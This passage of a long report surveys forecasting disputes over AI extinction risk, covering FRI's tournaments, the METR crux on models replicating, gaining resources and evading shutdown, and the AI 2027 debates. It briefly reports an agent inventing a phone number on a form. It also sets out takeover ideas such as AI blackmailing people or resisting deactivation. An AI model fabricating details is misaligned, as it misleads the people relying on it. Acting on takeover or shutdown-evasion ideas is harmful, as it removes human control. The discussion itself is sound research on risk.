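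McCluskey's main success at persuading someone about AI shows how slow the process could be. The person thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, so McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. He came to think the problem might be solvable, but McCluskey suspected he had several similar doubts that they never got around to discussing.

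McCluskey had less success persuading superforecasters who thought that recent progress in AI was hype. They knew of 75 years of exaggerated predictions about AI, and they remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts expected. McCluskey thought that by 2022 people in the industry had switched from exaggerating what their systems could do to understating it, but he had no convincing evidence ready.

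Karger replies to complaints about effort by pointing to FRI's 2023 project, whose participants spent far longer on AI alone and also hardly converged. A few more weeks would therefore probably not have closed the gap in the tournament.

The objection about incentives is weaker than it seems. Nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, but this also means that nobody had a financial reason to give a low number. Alexander adds that the outcome would barely distinguish between the groups. If people are still here in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that a 99.6% chance and the experts 97%, a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

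The choice of experts is a better reason for doubt. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. FRI says that its sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risks. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists, and people rarely spend that long working on existential risks if they think the risks are negligible, so experts chosen this way would probably give higher forecasts than AI researchers in general.

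The superforecasters had also been selected, in their case for skill at forecasting questions that resolve within a year or two and usually have some precedent. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to questions about AI in 2100.

Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When FRI asked members of the public for the probability of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, rather than as a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. Someone at FRI who worked on the tournament thought that the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible. But even a tenfold shift, one order of magnitude rather than six, would exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups on extinction caused by AI.

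Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the results. He was tempted to lower it further based on the numbers alone, but he trusted them less after reading McCluskey's account of the arguments behind them, some of which he thought were bad.

### What happened to the near-term forecasts

The superforecasters' record on other questions is the main reason to trust them about extinction. In September 2025, FRI published a first check of how well that record had held up in the tournament, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. (The total is higher than McCluskey's 59, presumably because FRI counts each date separately.)

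Both groups had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the findings, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
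| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were better on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, and the results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single outcome of this kind favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

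FRI's 2023 report had found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030. That is compatible with the later result, because two groups can agree on the most likely score but assign different probabilities to a much higher one.

The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In both cases the experts were further off because they had expected faster progress. A general tendency to expect rapid change would explain both these errors and their better forecasts on AI.

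Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

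Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

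FRI then looked at whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is the most direct test so far of whether an outsider can use forecasting records to choose between the camps, and the records didn't help. But the test isn't very powerful, because the participants were so similar in accuracy that a real relationship would have been hard to detect. Their scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and someone can forecast those well without understanding AI.

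The more worried group did better on the four AI questions, and an outsider might reasonably give those questions more weight. But they are about how fast AI would improve, while much of the dispute is about whether very capable AI would kill people. The superforecasters' answers show how little the first question settles the second. Even if they had learned in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast of extinction would still have been only 1%.

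FRI has since set up a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly about AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The panel's members answer questions rather than argue with each other, so this finding is evidence about their accuracy but can't show whether debate between the camps would improve it.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome.

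## Eight weeks of joint work by AI risk skeptics and concerned experts

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results thought the two sides had failed to converge because they spent too little time on AI. Others suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying. From April 1 to May 31, 2023, FRI tested these explanations by having 22 people work only on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

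The 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Several also had strong forecasting records. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first candidates for this group, and FRI then searched more widely, including among effective altruists.

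FRI chose people who disagreed strongly and were likely to collaborate well, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how opinion divides among superforecasters or AI experts in general. According to a remark on Astral Codex Ten, at least ten other superforecasters are very concerned about AI risk.

### What the participants did

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had more to read, and they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

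The skeptics' extra reading included Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three hour-long question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no comparable reading or sessions on skeptical arguments for the concerned group. The project was therefore a better test of whether the skeptics had missed the arguments for concern than of whether the concerned experts had spent too much time with people who agree with them.

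Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Most of the other discussion was on an online forum, where the moderators stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in total, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. Participants then spent about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. FRI used these estimates to calculate each participant's implied probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

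### Small changes, often for outside reasons

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptical group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

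Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typo. The skeptics' median moved slightly toward the concerned group, but their mean moved away from it.

Much of the concerned group's shift had little to do with the skeptics. GPT-4 had just become available, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts gave this as a reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, the kind of change the organizers had hoped for. A fifth wasn't necessarily less worried, but had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet FRI's definition of existential catastrophe.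 The sixth gave no reason.

FRI had no comparison group of concerned experts who only followed the news that spring, so nobody can tell how much of the five-point fall would have happened anyway.

### How well the groups understood each other

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups said the skeptical case depends on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little evidence there is beyond theory. Both said the concerned case depends on rapid progress, the difficulty of getting AI to act as people intend, and companies' incentives to hurry.

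The concerned participants had written that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics left this argument out when they described the concerned position.

This argument reverses the skeptics' leading argument, and a person's forecast depends heavily on which version they accept. Suppose six independent events each have a 50% chance. The probability of a catastrophe is 1.6% if the catastrophe requires all six, but 98.4% if survival does. Someone who can repeat the rest of the concerned group's case but leaves this out may still not see why that group's forecasts are so high.

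FRI's own staff judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would have had other people guess which camp had written each list. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants on both sides still thought the others misunderstood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding and lack of effort don't explain the disagreement. That conclusion seems fair for the skeptics, who had a reading list and 80 hours for the project.

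### Events that could happen by 2030

The groups' median forecasts for 2100 still differ when both groups imagine the same events happening by 2030, so different expectations for the next few years don't fully explain their disagreement.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptical | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
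| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
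| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

Even if AIs had killed large numbers of people twice by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast would be 13 times the skeptics'. The ratio is at least 20 for every other event in the table.

The skeptics doubted that very capable AI systems would soon become dangerous, but they didn't have low expectations of AI's abilities in every area. On a question about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, their median forecast was 20%, twice the concerned group's.

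Each group's most informative near-term question was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and the concerned participants from a change among five alignment researchers. These researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, included Nate Soares, who later spoke at the Harvard event. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers said such a change wouldn't affect their forecast at all. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

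FRI explains that people would expect peers they trust to have changed their minds for a good reason. This is sensible, but such a crux doesn't help an outsider much. It doesn't identify the fact about AI that would persuade the superforecasters, and an outsider who doesn't know which group to trust won't know how to interpret a change of mind in either group.

The theoretical solution to alignment is an even clearer case of evidence that only one side would accept. Both groups gave it a 5% chance. It would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the median skeptic's.

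Learning the answers to six questions would not change the median person's view of AI risk in either group. These include whether the US will require companies to test AI systems before releasing them and whether the economy will grow unusually fast. Many participants pointed out that 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since it had happened in the late 1990s.

Some questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, which is known as instrumental convergence. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this turned out to be worthless, partly because participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Participants may also have interpreted the same question differently. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned expert might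 imagine one that holds off a government, while a skeptic might imagine one that barely meets the technical criteria.

Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Within each group, people disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it to mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was on its way. Economists and AI researchers often argue about whether such growth will happen, and FRI suggests that they should spend more of that effort on what it would mean.

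### The best question for narrowing the gap

The best shared crux was the question about what METR might find by 2030. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. FRI formed all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant and calculated how much each question should reduce each pair's disagreement. The METR question came first for 49 pairs, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, while the next best question came first for seven.

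Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake gave METR a 15% chance of finding these abilities by 2030, and Yael gave it 31.5%.

If METR finds them, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Using a compromise probability of 22% that METR finds them, FRI reports that the gap should shrink by 5.35%, to 21.48 points.

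Those two figures are slightly inconsistent. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. The 5.35% is correct if we measure disagreement by KL divergence, and FRI seems to have reduced the original 22.7-point gap by that percentage. The percentage is therefore comparable with other scores for the value of discrimination (VOD). Either way, the project's best question would close about one point of a 23-point gap.

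Yael wouldn't expect the gap to narrow. Using Yael's 31.5%, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, because people can't expect their own forecasts to fall. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks METR probably won't find these abilities, which would reassure Yael. So most of the expected agreement comes from the skeptic's belief that the concerned expert will be wrong about 2030.

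The median skeptic would raise their forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found these abilities. This large increase is consistent with the discussions, in which skeptics didn't find theoretical arguments very persuasive but said they would take a real demonstration seriously. However, they gave this demonstration only a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One would add ten percentage points to a baseline of 35% because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Others would be slightly less worried because someone would have run a test good enough to catch the problem in time. A few thought these effects might cancel out.

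The answers also depended on how long people had to think. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe after a positive finding was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one. The two versions were worded slightly differently, but that probably doesn't explain a fourfold change. People had only ten minutes to consider most of the other cruxes.

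A footnote by Rosenberg and colleagues gives a counterexample to FRI's suggestion that no single question could close a large gap. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that the risk is 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By FRI's measure, finding out whether the growth happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

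FRI's real participants resembled Alice and Bob only in disagreeing about how likely METR was to make a positive finding, with medians of 1% and 25%. After a positive finding, the two groups would still be far apart on the probability of catastrophe, also at 1% and 25%.

Better questions may exist, and several answers together might have a larger effect than any single answer. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about such combinations, but nobody asked the participants in this project about them.

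### What the groups expect over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes within a thousand years at a median of 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%.

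| Chance of at least one severe outcome | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.)

Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and two groups can give similar numbers for different reasons. The first row seems more useful to someone making decisions now. The skeptics thought AI had about a 1 in 13 chance of causing one of these outcomes this century, roughly 60 times their forecast for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median on this broader question was less than five times the skeptics', whereas its final median for existential catastrophe was 167 times theirs.

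The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about one item on the list. They gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large drop in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. The groups differed most on whether an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by then, which the skeptics gave a 0.02% chance and the concerned group 12%.

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups were much further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

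The skeptics expected this long delay for several reasons. They thought some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars. They also thought machines would take longer to match people's physical abilities than their mental ones, and that an AI would need physical abilities to take control of resources. Some expected governments or companies to build powerful AI but not deploy it widely. The skeptics' median probability for that outcome was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

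Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up research into better AI and could act in the world by paying or blackmailing people. If so, it might not need robots, and dangerous AI could follow soon after powerful AI.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics argued that it could have a vast range of goals, few of which would involve killing everyone. One skeptic put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15% and thought some other skeptics would find even that high. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to kill every cockroach on Earth.

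The concerned participants thought an AI could cause extinction without aiming to. One compared this to how people have reshaped most of the planet's surface without consulting other mammals. Another argued that someone will eventually build a very capable system with a goal that has no natural limit, and that a system that is safe because its abilities are limited would be too weak to stop it.

The cockroach comparison is a good reply to the claim that AI would hate us, but a weaker one to the claim that AI would use up what we need. Cockroaches survive because they can live on what people leave behind. Many large mammals couldn't, and whether humans would be more like cockroaches or mammoths is close to the center of the dispute.

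### Different starting points

The last explanation FRI considered was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observations that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone quickly would be unprecedented. The concerned participants started from the disappearance of large mammals from most continents after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics doubted could predict much.

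Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) post disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One objected that it isn't a worldview unless the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects too, and that if they do it only for AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. FRI lists this as a question for future research.

Another commenter thought the difference came from the positions themselves. Skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why, probably in several steps. The first commenter accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. This one had also failed to persuade a group of careful people with excellent forecasting records.

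A third participant in the thread replied that the superforecasters had earned those records on political questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better. This is a fair point about who is better at forecasting AI, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If an argument is sound and doesn't depend on technical knowledge, we would expect it to persuade at least some intelligent people who spend 80 hours on it, yet no skeptic finished above 2%.

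FRI also noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and it wondered whether the groups differed in personality. This is only a guess, because each group had just 11 people and every skeptic was chosen partly for explaining forecasts well.

### Objections to the wording

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or collapsed for at least a million years. A collapse meant a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million. A commenter under FRI's post, who was about as worried as the concerned group, thought this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. AIs might kill billions of people and take permanent control of nearly all resources, but this wouldn't count if they kept the economy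 growing and left a few million people alive.

FRI replied that it had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to tell whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Its concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the problem. FRI had also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptical median 1%, so a less extreme definition reduced the gap but left most of it.

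The same commenter objected that AI could "displace" humans in ways that many people would welcome, such as by handing decisions over to AI advisers that serve them well or gradually merging with machines. FRI agreed that the question was "highly imperfect" and said it wished it had asked about AI far beyond human abilities. The gap between 2045 and 2450 is so large that the groups surely expect different futures, but we can't tell from it how much of either future they would consider bad.

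The label "skeptic" can also mislead. One of the 11 skeptics wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% is frighteningly high, and that AI risk is a serious and neglected problem. Another told FRI that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justifies the same policies as a 25% chance. Several of FRI's skeptics might have voted yes at the Munk Debate.

### The METR question since 2023

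For FRI's question to be answered yes, METR or a project with similar aims must conclude by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild" (outside a controlled environment).

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong couldn't tell how difficult the last condition was supposed to be. It could require a model only to keep spare copies running on rented computers, or to hold out inside secure private facilities, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Two evaluators could therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether it meets the condition. One skeptic in the project had noticed a similar problem, that a model might have all three abilities "but only barely".

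When the participants made their forecasts, the answer was fairly clearly no. In 2023, Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* described tests of GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to gain resources and evade human oversight. Her team didn't think those systems were capable enough to pose very large risks, but warned that this could change quickly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government tests starting in November 2023, found that models improved rapidly in every area tested. In some areas, performance was doubling every eight months and models were overtaking human experts. This makes a positive finding by 2030 more plausible than it looked to a skeptic who gave it a 1% chance in the spring of 2023.

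The criteria are met only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three abilities. General progress, or an incident in which a model exceeds its permissions, could be evidence for one or more of them but isn't enough to meet the criteria. A laboratory test may also not settle the third condition, which applies outside a controlled environment.

An evaluator could reach that conclusion at any time, and it would widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael. They would move closer together if no evaluator found these abilities by the deadline, but nobody can be sure of that until the end of 2030.

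## Joint papers, published dialogues and bets

Most participants in FRI's 2023 project appear in its report only as part of a median, so an outsider can't follow one person's reasoning from start to finish. But some of the best-known people in the dispute have argued with each other under their own names. A few have written together about what they agree on, or recorded competing forecasts of the same event.

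### A joint article from two camps

Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build AI far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to put a new technology to use.

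That November, the magazine Asterisk published Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint article by members of both groups. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, at which Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with both groups, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

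Much of the Asterisk article depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect that, until someone builds strong AGI, AI will be a tool that spreads gradually through the economy. They also think that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

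They also agree on some near-term predictions. By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore human experts on nearly all the benchmarks that companies were using in 2025. But nobody in either group would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both groups think strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's group agrees "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2028 in April to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

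About half of the eleven points of agreement concern policy, and a legislator could act on these without deciding which group is right about the future. The groups agree that nobody has solved aligning AI with human values, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems. They also agree that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced models, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up their own AI research.

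| Disagreement | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI could arise | Companies automate AI research | Only through a long feedback loop with the real world |
| When AI will stop failing at simple tasks | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| What self-improving AI would do | Cause an explosion in capabilities | Run into other limits, such as a lack of real-world data |
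| Whether other controls can make up for poor alignment | Only while AI is fairly weak | They will help to manage the effects of AI |

In FRI's terms, the two groups roughly agree on what would follow if strong AGI came soon and if it didn't, but disagree about how likely it is to come soon. This resembles the ideal double crux, in which answering one question resolves the whole disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful.

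However, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. Their clearest concession therefore depends on an event they might not agree had happened. The groups also didn't estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is what an outsider worried about AI risk would most like to know.

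### What would change their minds

A reader of the Asterisk article asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The article names hardly any such evidence, though the two sides said they were working on measurements to help distinguish between the futures they predict.

This is difficult because the workshop found no disagreement about the near future. Thompson (May 2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that economic growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%, and thought the normal-technology view fitted much of the evidence. But Kokotajlo's group had also agreed that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs, so evidence of this kind can't favor either group.

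Narayanan had been more specific in April 2025, in a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who thinks dangerous AI could arrive with little warning. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed his claim that AI must learn many tasks by doing them in real organizations, which limits how fast it can improve. He said that these observations would count against him or substantially change his view:

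- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- By 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant can send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it.
- An AI learns a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint, mostly in a laboratory.
- AI companies rapidly start letting AI make broad decisions internally, including decisions about large sums of money.

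Cotra suggested several of these tests herself. She said less about what would reassure her, although she would feel safer if AI turned out to need huge amounts of data for each job, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first. Narayanan therefore made more commitments that an outsider could check than Cotra did.

About five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough less. This is consistent with the list if "breakthrough" means a better model rather than a product people can rely on. They also said that self-improving AI was "not a crux for us", but conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it, which Lewis would probably call a strong consideration.

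Some of the tests have begun. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers with differing expectations about AI give AI agents long tasks in real settings. The group includes Narayanan but nobody from Kokotajlo's group. In the first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes and submitted it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. The agent lost track of its login details and needed help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the real one. The test cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied.

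This comes close to Narayanan's first test in one respect, because the agent finished a real task at a price few people would pay. But he asked for reliability, which a single run with two errors can't establish. In July 2026 the CRUX researchers reported on agents that had worked on two unpublished questions in AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Kokotajlo's scenario depends on AI doing this kind of work well, so the result is mild evidence against a fast version of it.

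Kokotajlo's group has also graded its own scenario, estimating that events had moved about 65% as fast as predicted and that AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of the predicted amount. Outsiders can learn something from the shortfall because the group had attached dates to its scenario, though a scenario that runs late may still come true.

### When written exchanges fail

Before the joint article, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had published a conventional rebuttal, *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*. In it, Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had argued in good faith but mostly talked past them, because the cruxes he identified weren't theirs.

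One dispute began with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing would have made them the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people forecast with polls, computers and training, so their claim had never been about biology. After reading his reply several times, they still couldn't work out where they and Alexander disagreed.

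An outside reader would do better to go back to the original prediction, because researchers can compare AI with teams of trained forecasters without first deciding what limits human ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations and had held eight to ten over the previous year. Each side can ask what a puzzling sentence means and get an answer at once. The participants edit the conversation before publishing it, so they can ask stupid questions without embarrassment.

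Longer exchanges may not produce a prediction either. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected the gains to spread among many competing projects, as they had in earlier periods of economic growth. The posts run to hundreds of pages, but the disputed event might have been decades away, and ordinary progress in the meantime was compatible with both positions.

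In 2021 Yudkowsky had a series of written discussions with Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and other AI safety researchers. Christiano expected AI to have large and visible economic effects before it became powerful enough to end human control. Yudkowsky thought the dangerous stage could come with much less warning. The two tried to find events on which their probabilities would differ greatly.

In the comments under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky recalled three events he had proposed because he thought they were more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own. The events were ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, each before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he expected people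 to have dealt with the risk from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. Two of the three events therefore didn't distinguish their views as Yudkowsky had thought.

Christiano was willing to bet Yudkowsky on economic growth, but they had trouble deciding when Yudkowsky would win. Christiano could collect if the economy doubled over four years. Yudkowsky would win if there was no time left for four years of growth, but someone would have to notice this while he could still spend the money. Christiano suggested paying him if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that it was "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out just before the end under somewhat arbitrary conditions.

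Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, to give him a chance to make a surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would be resolved in time. Christiano doubted that any bet would show that one of them was simply wrong, because he thinks events usually weaken a worldview a little rather than refute it.

### The Olympiad forecasts

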